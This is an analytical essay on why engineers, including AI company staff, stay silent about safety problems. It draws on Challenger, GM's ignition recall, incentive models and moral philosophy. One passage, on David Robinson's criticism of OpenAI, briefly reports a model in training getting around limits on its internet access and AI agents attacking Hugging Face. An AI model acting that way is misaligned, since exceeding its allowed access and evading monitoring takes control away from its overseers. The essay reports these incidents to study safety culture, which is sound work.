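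Vaughan found the same sequence repeated over several years, and it did not require anyone to break a rule or hide anything. Engineers noticed a sign of danger and officially acknowledged that the risk had risen. They reviewed the evidence, officially accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Each decision became a precedent for the next, so engineers came to compare new damage with the damage they had already accepted instead of with the original design.

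The successful flights were weaker evidence for their view than they seemed. Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th mission. A shuttle with a 4 percent chance of disaster on every flight would still have a 38 percent chance of completing 24 flights safely (0.96²⁴).

On the evening before the Challenger launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA in a teleconference not to launch. They wanted a temperature of at least 53°F (12°C), which was the temperature of the coldest previous launch and the one after which they had found the worst leakage past a seal. NASA's managers objected that a seal had also leaked on a warm launch. When asked for numbers, the engineer Roger Boisjoly could say only that the cold was "away from goodness". Thiokol's managers talked privately, overruled their engineers and recommended launching. When a NASA manager asked whether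 anybody on the call disagreed, no one answered.

Vaughan concluded that the managers had followed the rules of a culture that demanded measured evidence, and that years of accepted damage had made the engineers' warning look weak. She had expected to find managers who knowingly risked lives to keep to the schedule. Her account is persuasive about the years before the launch but less so about the last evening, when the engineers recognised the danger and spoke up, and people with more authority reversed their advice.

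NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after foam from its fuel tank damaged a wing. Foam had come off on earlier flights, and staff had begun to treat it as a maintenance matter. Many of the people involved were new since the loss of Challenger in 1986, which suggests that the habit belonged to the organisation rather than to particular people, although budget and schedule pressure had also persisted.

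The engineer's company could go through the same sequence. Somebody turns off the monitor for 5 percent of the test runs to meet a deadline, and the launch goes well. Next time, the monitor is off for 10 percent. By the time a third of the records are missing, her colleagues compare the figure with last month's, and if she mentions that the written standard is zero, she will sound fussy.

### The GM nod

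People can also discuss a problem openly, agree to fix it and do nothing. General Motors began recalling cars with faulty ignition switches in February 2014, more than a decade after its engineers first came across the fault. The switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. GM's board hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long.

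His report, published that year, describes the "GM nod", in which everyone in a meeting nods in agreement to a proposed plan and then leaves with no intention of carrying it out. Mary Barra, the chief executive, had told the investigators about it. The report also describes the "GM salute", in which people crossed their arms and pointed at others to show that the responsibility was someone else's. One committee after another considered the switch, and nobody took charge of fixing it.

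A nod that nobody acts on can do more harm than open disagreement. An engineer whose manager refuses her request knows to escalate it. If everyone in the meeting nods, she reasonably believes the matter is settled and stops pressing, and she may not discover her mistake until the fault has hurt somebody. Recording in the minutes which person will act, and by when, might prevent this.

The nod explains only part of the delay at GM. For years, many staff also failed to recognise that a stalling car was a safety defect, and classed it as an inconvenience to customers. The company's way of writing about faults probably did not help. A 2008 presentation advised staff to avoid the word "problem" and write "issue", "condition" or "matter" instead.

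### Robinson's case against OpenAI's culture

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, has made the most detailed recent argument that an AI company's culture is at fault. *The Atlantic* published his essay *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken* on 3 October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, helped to draft its preparedness framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches.

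Robinson agreed with other recent leavers that AI companies are not careful enough, but wrote that "we need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws", as Financial Express reported. He mainly criticised what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, seeing what goes wrong and strengthening the safeguards. He thinks this worked well for chatbots but guarantees occasional failures, which become larger as the systems become more capable. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him tracing the approach to an "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise, among people who have succeeded through extreme confidence.

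Robinson points to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and to a later failure, in which a model in training got around limits on its internet access. According to the Israeli newspaper Globes, the monitoring system was supposed to shut the model down automatically but only alerted staff. Robinson calls such incidents typical of an industry that works so quickly and flexibly, and notes that OpenAI's rival Anthropic has also disabled safeguards by mistake.

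David Robinson wants AI companies to run more like nuclear power stations or busy airports, where one person's error cannot cause a disaster. In an NPR interview (WBOI, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026), he gave the example of an aircraft mechanic who has slept badly and ticks the wrong box, but other checks catch the mistake. According to the Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare, he wrote that he never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft flying safely or running reactors without a meltdown.

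OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and said "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". He also said that OpenAI was strengthening security in its research and testing environments, training models to carry out tasks responsibly, working more with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring. The pauses are the most persuasive part of this answer, because a company that cared only about speed would not hold back a finished model. But a pause that follows an accident also fits Robinson's description of a company that fixes problems as they arise, so only a pause that came before anything had gone wrong would count strongly against him.

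Robinson saw the safety evidence for many launches, which makes him a better witness than most outsiders, but he is still one person explaining why he left. His complaint is also closer to the normalisation of deviance than to silence, since the incidents he cites show a company tolerating repeated failures rather than staff hiding their worries. OpenAI could carry out part of the remedy without changing its culture, by hiring nuclear and aviation engineers and making the monitor shut a model down without waiting for anyone.

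He also thinks that culture needs rules. He told NPR that government could make this kind of redundancy an expectation, and Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* summarises his argument in another interview as a case for regulation. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he felt that he should have stayed to fight for a change in OpenAI's thinking, but found this nearly impossible at the speed the company was moving. He was a senior member of the safety staff, so a junior engineer would probably be even less able to change the culture from inside.

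### Whether culture only reflects what the company rewards

Supporters of the incentives explanation reply that staff copy the colleagues who get ahead, and that companies decide who gets ahead. Edgar Schein, who wrote one of the standard textbooks on organisational culture, said that one of the main ways leaders create a culture is through how they hand out rewards and status. On this view, people learn from their colleagues what the company rewards, and calling the result "culture" adds little to the explanation.

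The cases in this section give the objection considerable support. NASA was a vital customer for Thiokol, whose managers had to decide whether to disappoint it. The Valukas report found that GM's staff heard both that cost was irrelevant when safety was at issue and that cost was everything. Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI safety team until 2024, said when he left that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2025), a complaint about priorities as much as habits. Another former OpenAI researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI. He linked it to the growing influence of the company's communications and lobbying staff over what was appropriate to publish (Fortune, 2024), which suggests that someone had the power to block publication more than it suggests an unwritten expectation.

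Defenders of the cultural explanation answer that organisations with similar pay can differ greatly in candour. The cleanest comparisons come from inside a single employer. In the 1990s Edmondson studied nursing units in two hospitals and found that those with more approachable managers reported more medication errors, apparently because their nurses were more willing to admit them. Nurses in the same hospital earn much the same whichever unit they work in, so the comparison shows that candour depends on more than pay. It doesn't show that rewards and penalties are irrelevant, because a nurse whose manager humiliates people for mistakes still has an incentive to hide them.

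AI companies should also make a good comparison, since they compete for many of the same people. Former OpenAI safety researchers founded Anthropic because of their concerns about safety. Yet Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research, wrote on leaving in February 2026 that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" (quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*). He did not say exactly what he had seen. His letter is weak evidence, but it does not support the idea that a company can escape these pressures by starting with a different culture. Public resignations also do not measure how freely the remaining staff speak in meetings.

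A better argument for treating culture as a separate cause is that it can outlast the rewards that produced it. Staff who learned never to bring bad news to one manager may go on withholding it from another who would thank them for it. And in the meeting of ten, seven people would start talking if they found out about one another, even if no one's pay changed.

A company could easily test this by asking all ten people anonymously, before the launch meeting, whether they are worried, and showing them the result. If several of the seven then speak up, they had kept quiet because they misread their colleagues. If everyone knows that seven of the ten are worried and still nobody will sign a request to repeat the runs, the seven are probably afraid of what would happen to them, or doubt that it would do any good.

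## The view that the failure lies in rewards, penalties and authority

Supporters of the incentives explanation think that most staff who see a safety problem understand it and care about it, but risk a good deal by speaking up and nothing by keeping quiet. For example, an engineer who asks for two more days of testing annoys her manager this week. If she says nothing and the model later harms somebody, probably nobody will ask who had noticed the problem.

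Rewards and penalties affect whether an employee tries to get tests repeated, but whether she succeeds depends partly on who has the authority to decide. A company could stop punishing people who object and still leave every decision to the person in charge of the launch.

Engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research organisations described both obstacles to the University of Manchester researchers. They could name safeguards they wanted to add, but said that raising concerns hurt their careers and that their employers rewarded speed over rigour. Alessia Vlasceanu, who led the study, concludes that training individual engineers harder will not solve the problem. Her interviews are good evidence of what engineers believe is stopping them, but weaker evidence of what does stop them, since few people would tell an interviewer that they noticed a danger and didn't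 care enough to act.

### What managers learn about promotion

In *Moral Mazes* (1988), the sociologist Robert Jackall described how managers at large American companies learn what to ignore. He did his fieldwork in the 1980s, mainly at a chemical company, a textile company and a public relations firm, and studied 18 whistleblowers in 13 organisations.

*Moral Mazes Redux* (Jackall, 2009) describes managers who learned that hard work and talent did not necessarily earn promotion. Success depended on how bosses and colleagues interpreted their performance, so ambitious managers adjusted their dress, vocabulary and opinions to suit them. They also had to make the people around them feel morally comfortable. One former vice-president told Jackall that what is right in a corporation is whatever the man above you wants. A manager at the chemical company said that speaking out had hurt him and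 that the label of troublemaker was very hard to lose.

They also learned that blame rarely reached the person who deserved it. A manager could skimp on maintenance, report good figures and win a promotion before the equipment broke down, leaving a successor to take the blame. Jackall calls this outrunning one's mistakes. The blogger alper, in *Moral Mazes by Robert Jackall*, quotes a passage in which a company lawyer explains that nobody would ever trace a problem to him if he had changed jobs before it came to light.

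Bosses could also choose not to know how work gets done. In Jackall's account, a boss asks for a subordinate's best thinking on a problem and replies "I think you can do better than that" until the subordinate arrives at the solution the boss already had in mind. The boss gets the result without learning what the subordinate had to do to achieve it. The head of a model launch might similarly keep sending back a testing plan because it takes too long, until somebody switches off the monitor without being told to.

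A software company has better records than a chemical company had in the 1980s, and its logs may well record who switched off the monitor, but they are much less likely to record who noticed and said nothing. Better tracking could therefore discourage people from causing faults without doing much to get faults reported.

Jackall concluded that the moral rules managers follow at work become indistinguishable from the rules for getting ahead. In an interview, Laroche and Jackall (2006) discuss the energy company Enron, which had an elaborate code of ethics long before its collapse. Jackall saw no necessary connection between such codes and managers' daily behaviour. This supports the view that culture follows rewards. But he also found that managers who got little guidance from above took their moral cues from one another, which is close to the cultural explanation.

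His evidence comes from ambitious managers in old, hierarchical companies, and he admitted that he had not done extensive fieldwork in decentralised ones. An engineer who does not want to become a manager and could find another job within a month has less reason to please her boss.

### Rewarding one thing and hoping for another

Managers can create these incentives without meaning to. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of a 1975 article, collects cases in which organisations reward the behaviour they are trying to discourage. Companies hope for quality but often reward "shipping on schedule, even with defects". They hope people will report bad news early, but reward those who report good news, true or not, and who agree with the boss.

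In one of Kerr's cases, an insurance company wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately, and measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers who received too little complained, but those who received too much usually kept quiet, and new staff soon learned the motto "When in doubt, pay it out!" An AI company that judged its testing by the number of incidents in the monitoring records would make the same mistake, because a run that left no records would count as having no incidents.

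According to Kerr, doctors would rather call a healthy person ill than an ill person healthy, because a missed illness can bring guilt, embarrassment and a lawsuit. An engineer before a launch has reason to make the opposite error and call a doubtful model safe, because everyone sees a needless delay at once, whereas a missed danger may take months to appear, if it ever does.

Kerr's examples are better at showing that a reward favours the wrong behaviour than at showing how much it changes what people do. In Broward County, Florida, psychiatrists earned $325 for examining an elderly or disabled person whom they judged incapacitated and $125 for one they judged competent. Of 598 cases completed in 1993, 570 (95 percent) ended in a finding of incapacity. Kerr clearly thinks the fees were to blame, but families and officials may mostly bring cases in which incapacity is already clear, and he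 gives no figures from a county that paid the same fee for either finding.

Kerr attributes such schemes partly to managers' fondness for simple, countable standards, and partly to some work being much easier to see than the rest. He also allows that an organisation may be hypocritical and getting what it wanted all along. *On the folly of punishing A while hoping for A* (Skaggs, Manz and colleagues, 2018) describes a more extreme mistake, in which organisations punish the very behaviour they most want. For example, a company might ask for candour and then give its most candid engineer a poor performance review.

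### Why a bonus for speed can reduce care

Rewarding speed can make people less careful as well as faster, so a company may have to trade some speed for care, or some care for speed, even if it adds a safety course. The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) showed why in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They start from a dispute about paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not measure.

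In the simplest version, the engineer divides her time between two tasks. She spends *s* hours on shipping, which the company can measure, and *c* hours on care, such as reading logs, which it cannot. Her pay is

pay = *w* + *a* × *s*

where *w* is a fixed wage and *a* is the bonus for each hour's worth of shipping. Working also has a personal cost to her, *C*(*s* + *c*), which depends only on her total hours, so an hour of reading logs is exactly as tiring as an hour of shipping. She chooses *s* and *c* to make *w* + *a* × *s* − *C*(*s* + *c*) as large as possible.

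If she moves one hour from care to shipping, her pay rises by *a* and the work is no harder for her, because her total hours stay the same. With any bonus above zero, she therefore moves every hour to shipping and spends none on care. With no bonus, she gains nothing by moving an hour and is willing to divide her time however her manager asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people are happy to work up to a point, so she still puts in some hours for a fixed wage. If the product is worthless without any care, the company does best to pay no bonus, even though it can measure shipping and a bonus would make her work longer.

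In practice, nobody abandons care for a bonus of one dollar. The extreme result depends on the assumption that an hour of one task can replace an hour of the other at no extra cost to her. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a more general formula. Leaving aside the cost of making her income less certain, the best bonus is

*a* = *B*ₛ − *k* × *B*꜀

where *B*ₛ is what one more hour of shipping is worth to the company, *B*꜀ is what one more hour of care is worth, and *k* is the number of hours of care she gives up for each extra hour of shipping.

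For example, an hour of shipping might be worth $100 to the company and an hour of care $150. If each extra hour of shipping displaces half an hour of care (*k* = 0.5), the best bonus is $100 − 0.5 × $150 = $25. If it displaces 0.7 of an hour, the result is −$5, and the company should not reward shipping at all. But *k* can be negative if doing one task makes the other easier. An engineer who automates her tests might ship faster and check more, and a larger bonus would then make sense.

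A company can address this problem by weakening the bonus for shipping or trying to measure care. One possible measure comes from failure mode and effects analysis, a method that engineers have used on the space shuttle and in nuclear power stations. As Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) explain in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, staff list the ways a system could fail and score each from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and detection. They multiply the three scores to decide which failures to deal with first. Because staff assign the scores themselves, paying them to reduce the total would probably lower the scores whether or not the system became safer.

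Rismani and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which Martelaro and colleagues interviewed eight people about using hazard analysis, a related method, on machine-learning systems. The obstacles included a lack of incentives for teams and the pace of the industry. The sample is small, but these obstacles fit the model, since analysing hazards takes time from work that employers reward.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend dividing the work so that one person does the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another does the rest. An AI company could give its product engineers bonuses for shipping and its safety engineers a fixed salary. This protects the time safety engineers spend on careful work, but it also separates the people who find faults from the people who ship the model.

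Holmstrom and Milgrom say the model best suits jobs paid by piece rate or commission, whereas most AI engineers earn a salary and company shares. A promotion committee that counts launches would still have much the same effect as a bonus, but more slowly and less certainly. The model also assumes that time spent being careful improves the product directly, but an engineer who reads the logs produces only a finding, which somebody else can ignore.

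### Knowing what is right and being unable to do it

In 1984 the ethicist Andrew Jameton coined the term "moral distress" for what nurses feel when they know the right thing to do but their institution makes it almost impossible. In *What Moral Distress in Nursing History Could Suggest about the Future*, Jameton (2017) divides the definition into psychological distress, a constraint on acting, and knowledge of what is right. One of his examples is the distress of causing pain while caring for a dying patient.

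The engineer would be in this position if everyone agreed with her but nobody had the power to postpone the launch. She would feel worse than a colleague who never opened the log. Ethics training that made her more sensitive to such problems but gave her no more power over them could increase her distress and change nothing else. She might then leave or learn to stop looking for problems.

An engineer can feel moral distress even when the institution was right to block her. The University of Essex's *What is Moral Distress?* criticises Jameton's definition of moral distress for covering only people who have correctly identified the right thing to do. If the engineer didn't know that another team had already repeated the runs with full monitoring, she would feel just as bad, but the head of the launch would have been right to go ahead.

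Later writers have also widened the idea of a constraint. All 18 studies in the review *Moral distress* include constraints in their definitions. Many describe institutional obstacles, and others include personal limitations. Under the wider definition, an engineer who lacks the nerve to speak and one who lacks the authority to stop a launch could both have moral distress. Only Jameton's original definition, in which the constraint is institutional, supports the view that authority is the problem.

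### A worked example

An invented example shows how these pressures could combine. An employee is deciding whether to press for a repeat of the tests, and she speaks up if

*p* × *b* > *q* × *L* + *e*

On the left, *p* is the chance that speaking up changes the decision, and *b* is what the repeat is worth to her, measured as the most she would pay for it herself. On the right, *q* is the chance of retaliation, *L* is how much she would lose from it, and *e* is the effort of raising the matter. The incentives explanation assumes that she loses nothing by keeping quiet.

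She cares a great deal about the repeat, which is worth $200,000 to her, but she thinks she has a 5 percent chance of changing the decision. She puts the chance of retaliation at 10 percent and its cost at $1,000,000 in lost pay, shares and prospects. She counts the effort of speaking up as a $5,000 cost. Speaking up therefore has an expected benefit of 0.05 × $200,000 = $10,000 and an expected cost of 0.10 × $1,000,000 + $5,000 = $105,000, so she keeps quiet.

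The company could try several reforms. Training might make her care 50 percent more about the tests. A better culture might double her chance of being heard and halve the chance of retaliation. Legal protection or compensation might reduce the harm she would suffer from retaliation by 90 percent. Or the company could give her the authority to stop the launch until somebody repeats the tests, which would raise her chance of success to 80 percent.

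| Reform | What changes | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Does she speak up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $10,000 | $105,000 | No |
| Training | *b* = $300,000 | $15,000 | $105,000 | No |
| Culture | *p* = 0.10, *q* = 0.05 | $20,000 | $55,000 | No |
| Protection | *L* = $100,000 | $10,000 | $15,000 | No |
| Protection and culture | *p* = 0.10, *q* = 0.05, *L* = $100,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | Yes |
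| Authority to stop work | *p* = 0.80 | $160,000 | $105,000 | Yes |

Only the last two reforms make speaking up worthwhile for her. Training does little because the company is unlikely to listen to her, so each extra dollar in *b*, the measure of how much she cares, adds only five cents to the benefit of speaking up. For training alone to work, *b* would have to pass $2.1 million, more than ten times its starting value.

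These results depend on the chosen numbers. If she began with a 40 percent chance of changing the decision, the expected benefit would be $80,000, and the same training would raise it to $120,000, enough to make her speak up. Training may therefore work well in a company where managers already listen to staff. In the original example, training and protection together make the expected benefit and the expected cost equal, at exactly $15,000 each, so the combination would have succeeded with slightly more generous protection.

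The benefit of authority is also less certain than it looks in the table. The calculation assumes that the chance of retaliation stays at 10 percent, but stopping a launch will annoy more people than sending an email about it. If that chance rose above 15.5 percent, she would go back to keeping quiet. If a company gave engineers the power to stop a launch and then passed over the first person who used it for promotion, engineers would soon stop using it.

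A real engineer does not know these probabilities and may badly misjudge them. If she has heard that the company dismissed one colleague after a complaint, she may put the chance of retaliation at 50 percent when it is really 2 percent. The company would then need to convince her that the risk is low, and a new policy may not do that by itself.

### People who act at a loss

One objection to this view is that some people speak up even when they expect to lose by it. The Amsterdam students who reported the dangerous study had nothing to gain, and some whistleblowers give up careers. Such people may not weigh what they stand to gain or lose. They think they have a duty to speak, and they give little thought to whether it will work.

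Both main theories accept that people may do some good work without being rewarded for it. When some employees care about doing their job well without any formal reward, Kerr says, the employer is only a "fortunate bystander". Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that teachers would teach some thinking skills without extra pay. In their simplest model, the employee is willing to take care until somebody offers her a bonus for something else.

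The worked example can also include duty. Let *d* be what it is worth to her to have done the right thing, whether or not anyone listens. She then speaks up if *p* × *b* + *d* is greater than *q* × *L* + *e*. With no reform, *d* would have to be more than $95,000, and few people would value doing the right thing that highly. The culture reform lowers this threshold to $35,000, and protection lowers it to $5,000. Protection failed in the table because the table left out duty, and even a modest sense of duty would be enough to make protection work.

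The personal and incentives explanations are less opposed than they first appear. The more an employee stands to lose by speaking up, the stronger her sense of duty must be, and the company can change what she stands to lose much more quickly than it can change anyone's character.

### Whether a price weakens duty

A more troubling objection is that people may stop treating something as a duty once it has a price. In a 2000 study, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini looked at day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, some of which began fining parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they saw lateness as a service they could buy. When the centres dropped the fine, lateness did not fall back to its earlier level.

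An AI company could make a similar mistake by offering $2,000 for each safety concern. An engineer who would have reported the missing records out of conscience might instead decide that $2,000 isn't worth the trouble. The payment would slightly raise the benefit of speaking up, but perhaps reduce *d* in the example by much more.

Payment can also affect how soon people report. Kerr complains that American whistleblowers who can collect up to 30 percent of the amount of a fraud have a reason to let it grow before reporting it. If a fraud grows by $1 million a month, each month of waiting could add as much as $300,000 to the reward, although someone else might report it first. Finding out whether people really wait requires field evidence.

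Kerr wanted organisations to align their whole reward system with the behaviour they hoped for. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) argues that much of the later work on accounting and control reduced that system to incentive pay, and treated measuring and paying for a behaviour as enough to produce it.

The objection applies much less to the two reforms that worked in the example, because neither pays people for acting on their conscience. Protection removes a penalty for doing what the engineer already thinks is right, and the authority to stop work makes her more likely to succeed. Having that authority might even strengthen her sense of duty, since she could no longer tell herself that the decision was someone else's.

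Paying for each concern would also give engineers a reason to report every blank column they found, including those caused by storage faults. The safety team would then have to read through all the reports to find the one that mattered.

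## The view that holding back is often justified

Defenders of holding back think that an employee who sees a possible danger and does nothing has often made a reasonable choice, whereas the personal, cultural and incentives explanations all rest on the assumption that she has failed somehow. She may have misjudged the risk. If the safety team did read all those reports, for example, it might find that most concerned storage faults and that the engineers who filed them would have done better to check first. She may also do more good by staying on good terms with the company, or her refusal may change nothing because somebody else would do the work. Even if speaking up would help, it may harm her more than anyone can fairly ask her to accept.

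Any of these reasons can be true, but all of them are convenient for staff who would rather not act, and several resemble the excuses on Bandura's list. It therefore matters how much inaction each one would justify.

### The chance that she is wrong

Well-informed people inside AI companies disagree about how dangerous their models are, so a worried employee may be mistaken. But she can have good reason to act even if she thinks she is probably wrong. Suppose that when monitoring records are missing, the model has a serious fault one time in ten. Repeating the tests would cost the company $1 million, and releasing a faulty model would do $50 million of harm. If the repeat would catch the fault, it prevents an expected $5 million of harm, so the company should repeat the tests despite a 90 percent chance that nothing is wrong. The repeat is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault is above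 2 percent ($1 million ÷ $50 million). If a faulty model would do only $5 million of harm, the chance would have to be above 20 percent.

How confident she needs to be also depends on what she plans to do. Asking the monitoring team about a blank column takes someone ten minutes. Telling a journalist about a danger that doesn't exist could damage the company and the reputations of colleagues who did nothing wrong. Doubts that might rightly stop her from calling a newspaper are therefore a poor reason not to send an email.

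The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe another reason for caution, which they call the unilateralist's curse. When many well-meaning people can each take a drastic step alone, one of them will probably do so by mistake, because only the person who most overestimates its value has to decide to act. If forty employees can open the same log, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding to go to the press, the chance that at least one will do so is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87 percent. An employee can reduce this risk by asking a few colleagues what they think before acting, because they can correct a mistaken worry only if they hear about it.

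Deferring to superiors for their broader knowledge makes sense only if they also know about the problem. The head of the launch knows about the schedule, the scores and the other teams' tests, but may not know that a third of the records are missing. If the engineer assumes that her superiors know, and they assume that she would have told them of any problem, the company makes its decision without taking the missing records into account.

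### Influence from inside

An employee might reasonably let a small problem pass to keep her influence for a larger one. If she resigns in protest, she gets a week of attention but loses her access to the logs and to some of the meetings, and she can no longer argue inside the company about the next model. She can also usually go to the press only once, since the company is unlikely to trust her with anything sensitive again.

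AI staff may have more influence than most employees. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 commentary by a venture capitalist, notes that they have pushed back against military contracts and pressed executives to create oversight bodies. When one company's board fired its chief executive, staff got him back by threatening to leave en masse. This shows how much power they can have together, but it worked because they were willing to leave, and they used that power to restore a boss. Even so, according to the commentary, perhaps no single employee can stop a release.

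The usual reply is that insiders adapt to their employer's aims before they use their influence. James Thomson, who worked on Asian policy in the US government until 1966, described this in a 1968 essay on the Vietnam War. Officials with doubts kept quiet on one decision so that they would be "effective" on a later one, which Thomson called the effectiveness trap. The government also made its doubters comfortable. President Johnson would greet one of them as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing", and everyone at the meeting could feel that they had heard the other side. Jackall's managers similarly adjusted their opinions to suit their bosses.

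Whether the engineer should wait depends heavily on how likely she is to leave or stop caring in the meantime. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she has a 20 percent chance of changing a decision if she protests now, and would have a 30 percent chance in two years, when she is more senior. If there is a 40 percent chance that she will have left or stopped caring by then, waiting gives her only a 0.6 × 30 = 18 percent chance of success. If that risk is 20 percent, waiting gives her a 24 percent chance and is the better choice.

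She will find it hard to estimate how much she will adapt, because each concession will seem sensible when she makes it. She could write down now what would make her object formally and what would make her resign, and give the list to a friend outside the company. If several of the things on the list have happened three years later and she has done nothing, she has probably adapted. She was right to stay if she has used her position to win some changes.

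### The work that someone else would do

In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support. An older colleague can get him a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a keener man who will push the research along faster. If only consequences matter, George should apparently take the job. Williams thought this reasoning left out George's integrity, because we each have a special responsibility for our own actions, beyond our responsibility for other people's.

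Someone who builds AI models could reason, like George, that others would do the work if she left, but she may be wrong. According to Brookings, an AI technologist once estimated that about 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, and some researchers were earning $5 million or more a year. The number of such people has grown, and the commentary concedes that others replace those who resign, "often with similar ideas". Still, if a company takes three months to replace a specialist, her departure affects the work for those three months.

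An engineer who refuses to sign off a set of test results is much easier to replace. Her manager can ask the man at the next desk, who may sign within the hour. But he now has to decide for himself, knowing that she has refused, whereas he might have signed without thinking if she had signed first. Granovetter's threshold model suggests that one refusal can be enough to prompt another.

Some harms also come from many people each contributing a little. In a 1975 paper, Jonathan Glover imagined a hundred hungry bandits who raid a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit steals one person's lunch, he has clearly done wrong. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl, no villager would notice the loss of a single bean, but the whole village still goes hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for his share of the harm, which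 is still one lunch. A hundred engineers who each skip a small check could do similar damage without any of them making a noticeable difference.

### Many hands

When a large organisation does harm, it can be hard to find anybody to blame. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is difficult even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson wanted to judge individual officials by what they had contributed and by what they knew and could choose. He did not think that blaming the person at the top, or the organisation as a whole, solved the problem.

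Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the idea to computing in the 1990s. One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, some of them fatal. The software had faults, the designers had left out hardware locks used on earlier models, the error messages were obscure, and the manufacturer was slow to accept that its machine was to blame. Nissenbaum worried that people have little reason to prevent such accidents if nobody has to answer for them.

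If two mechanics independently skip the same brake check, each is fully to blame for skipping it. When many people contribute to an outcome, responsibility seems to disappear only if we treat blame as a fixed amount to be divided among them, so that each of a hundred contributors gets 1 percent. We can instead ask what each person knew, what she did and what else she could have done.

Santoro (2023), in *Whistleblowing and Complicity in Normative Theorizing on Political Corruption*, argues that people in a hierarchy bear different degrees of responsibility for wrongdoing because they differ in their power to counteract it. An engineer who cannot delay a launch is less responsible for it than the executive who can, but she is still responsible for whether she told the executive about the missing records.

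### Divided roles

In a 1999 essay, the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre imagined a man called J, who scheduled trains in a society where everyone had a strictly defined role. Early in J's career, his superiors told him to take no interest in what the trains carried. The trains later carried munitions, and then Jews to extermination camps. J said afterwards that he had not known, that it was not for someone in his position to know, and that he had done his duty.

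MacIntyre thought that people can be moral agents only if they see themselves as more than the roles they occupy and have places where others will question their choices and expect an answer. A society that gives every role separate standards takes those places away. MacIntyre had seen a milder version of this separation in a study of American power companies, whose executives gave somewhat different answers to much the same question depending on whether they were answering as executives, parents or concerned citizens.

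J's society had weakened his ability to judge what he was doing, but MacIntyre did not think this excused him. People in J's position help keep their own lives divided by refusing to ask certain questions and learning not to notice that they have refused.

AI companies also divide roles, usually for good reasons, since a monitoring specialist will do the monitoring better than an engineer who maintains the test software. The engineer can rely on the monitoring team without being like J. She starts to resemble him when she sees that a third of the records are missing and tells herself that monitoring is not her job.

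*Excuses, excuses* (Griffin, Green and Welie, 2025) applies MacIntyre's argument to AI developers, who are central to building AI but whom the industry treats as marginal on moral questions. It also draws on Arthur Applbaum, a political philosopher who doubts that a professional role can make an otherwise wrong act permissible. One of Applbaum's cases was Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who served Louis XVI and then beheaded him after the Revolution. Sanson could have justified his work under any regime if doing one's job well were a complete defence.

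Using existing studies of developers, Griffin, Green and Welie find that developers, unlike J, see themselves as responsible for more than their role. But they lack a strong community to which they can submit their choices for ethical scrutiny, and many of their workplaces make it hard to act on their judgement. *The Ethical Agency of AI Developers*, an earlier study by the same three researchers, draws on interviews with 40 developers. *The ethical wisdom of AI developers* (Griffin, 2024) lists barriers to good ethical judgement, including the industry's fixation on innovation, the narrow scope of technical work, the lack of time for reflection and dialogue, and incentives that favour profits and prestige.

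People who agree to an interview about ethics may take more responsibility than their colleagues, so these studies cannot show how common J's attitude is in the industry. But the lack of a community would matter even to a conscientious developer. If nobody questions her reasoning, she is more likely to misjudge a danger, and she has less reason to trust her judgment even when it is correct.

Dominic Burbidge used MacIntyre's work to argue that AI ethics should begin with the moral habits of the people who write the code. *Making Coders Moral Is Not a Good Enough Answer to AI Ethics*, a reply in The New Atlantis, argues that this is not enough. The example of J favours the reply, since he had thoroughly learned the habits of duty and responsibility his society taught him.

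### How much she has to give up

An employee who goes public may lose a great deal, even if they are right and people would listen to them. Some whistleblowers have gone to prison. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, asks whether we should therefore treat whistleblowing as supererogatory, meaning good but beyond the call of duty. In 2015 Tyler Shultz, an employee of the blood-testing company Theranos, told a state regulator that the firm was deceiving people about how well its products worked. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics*, the company's lawyers hounded him and his family, which cost them hundreds of thousands of dollars.

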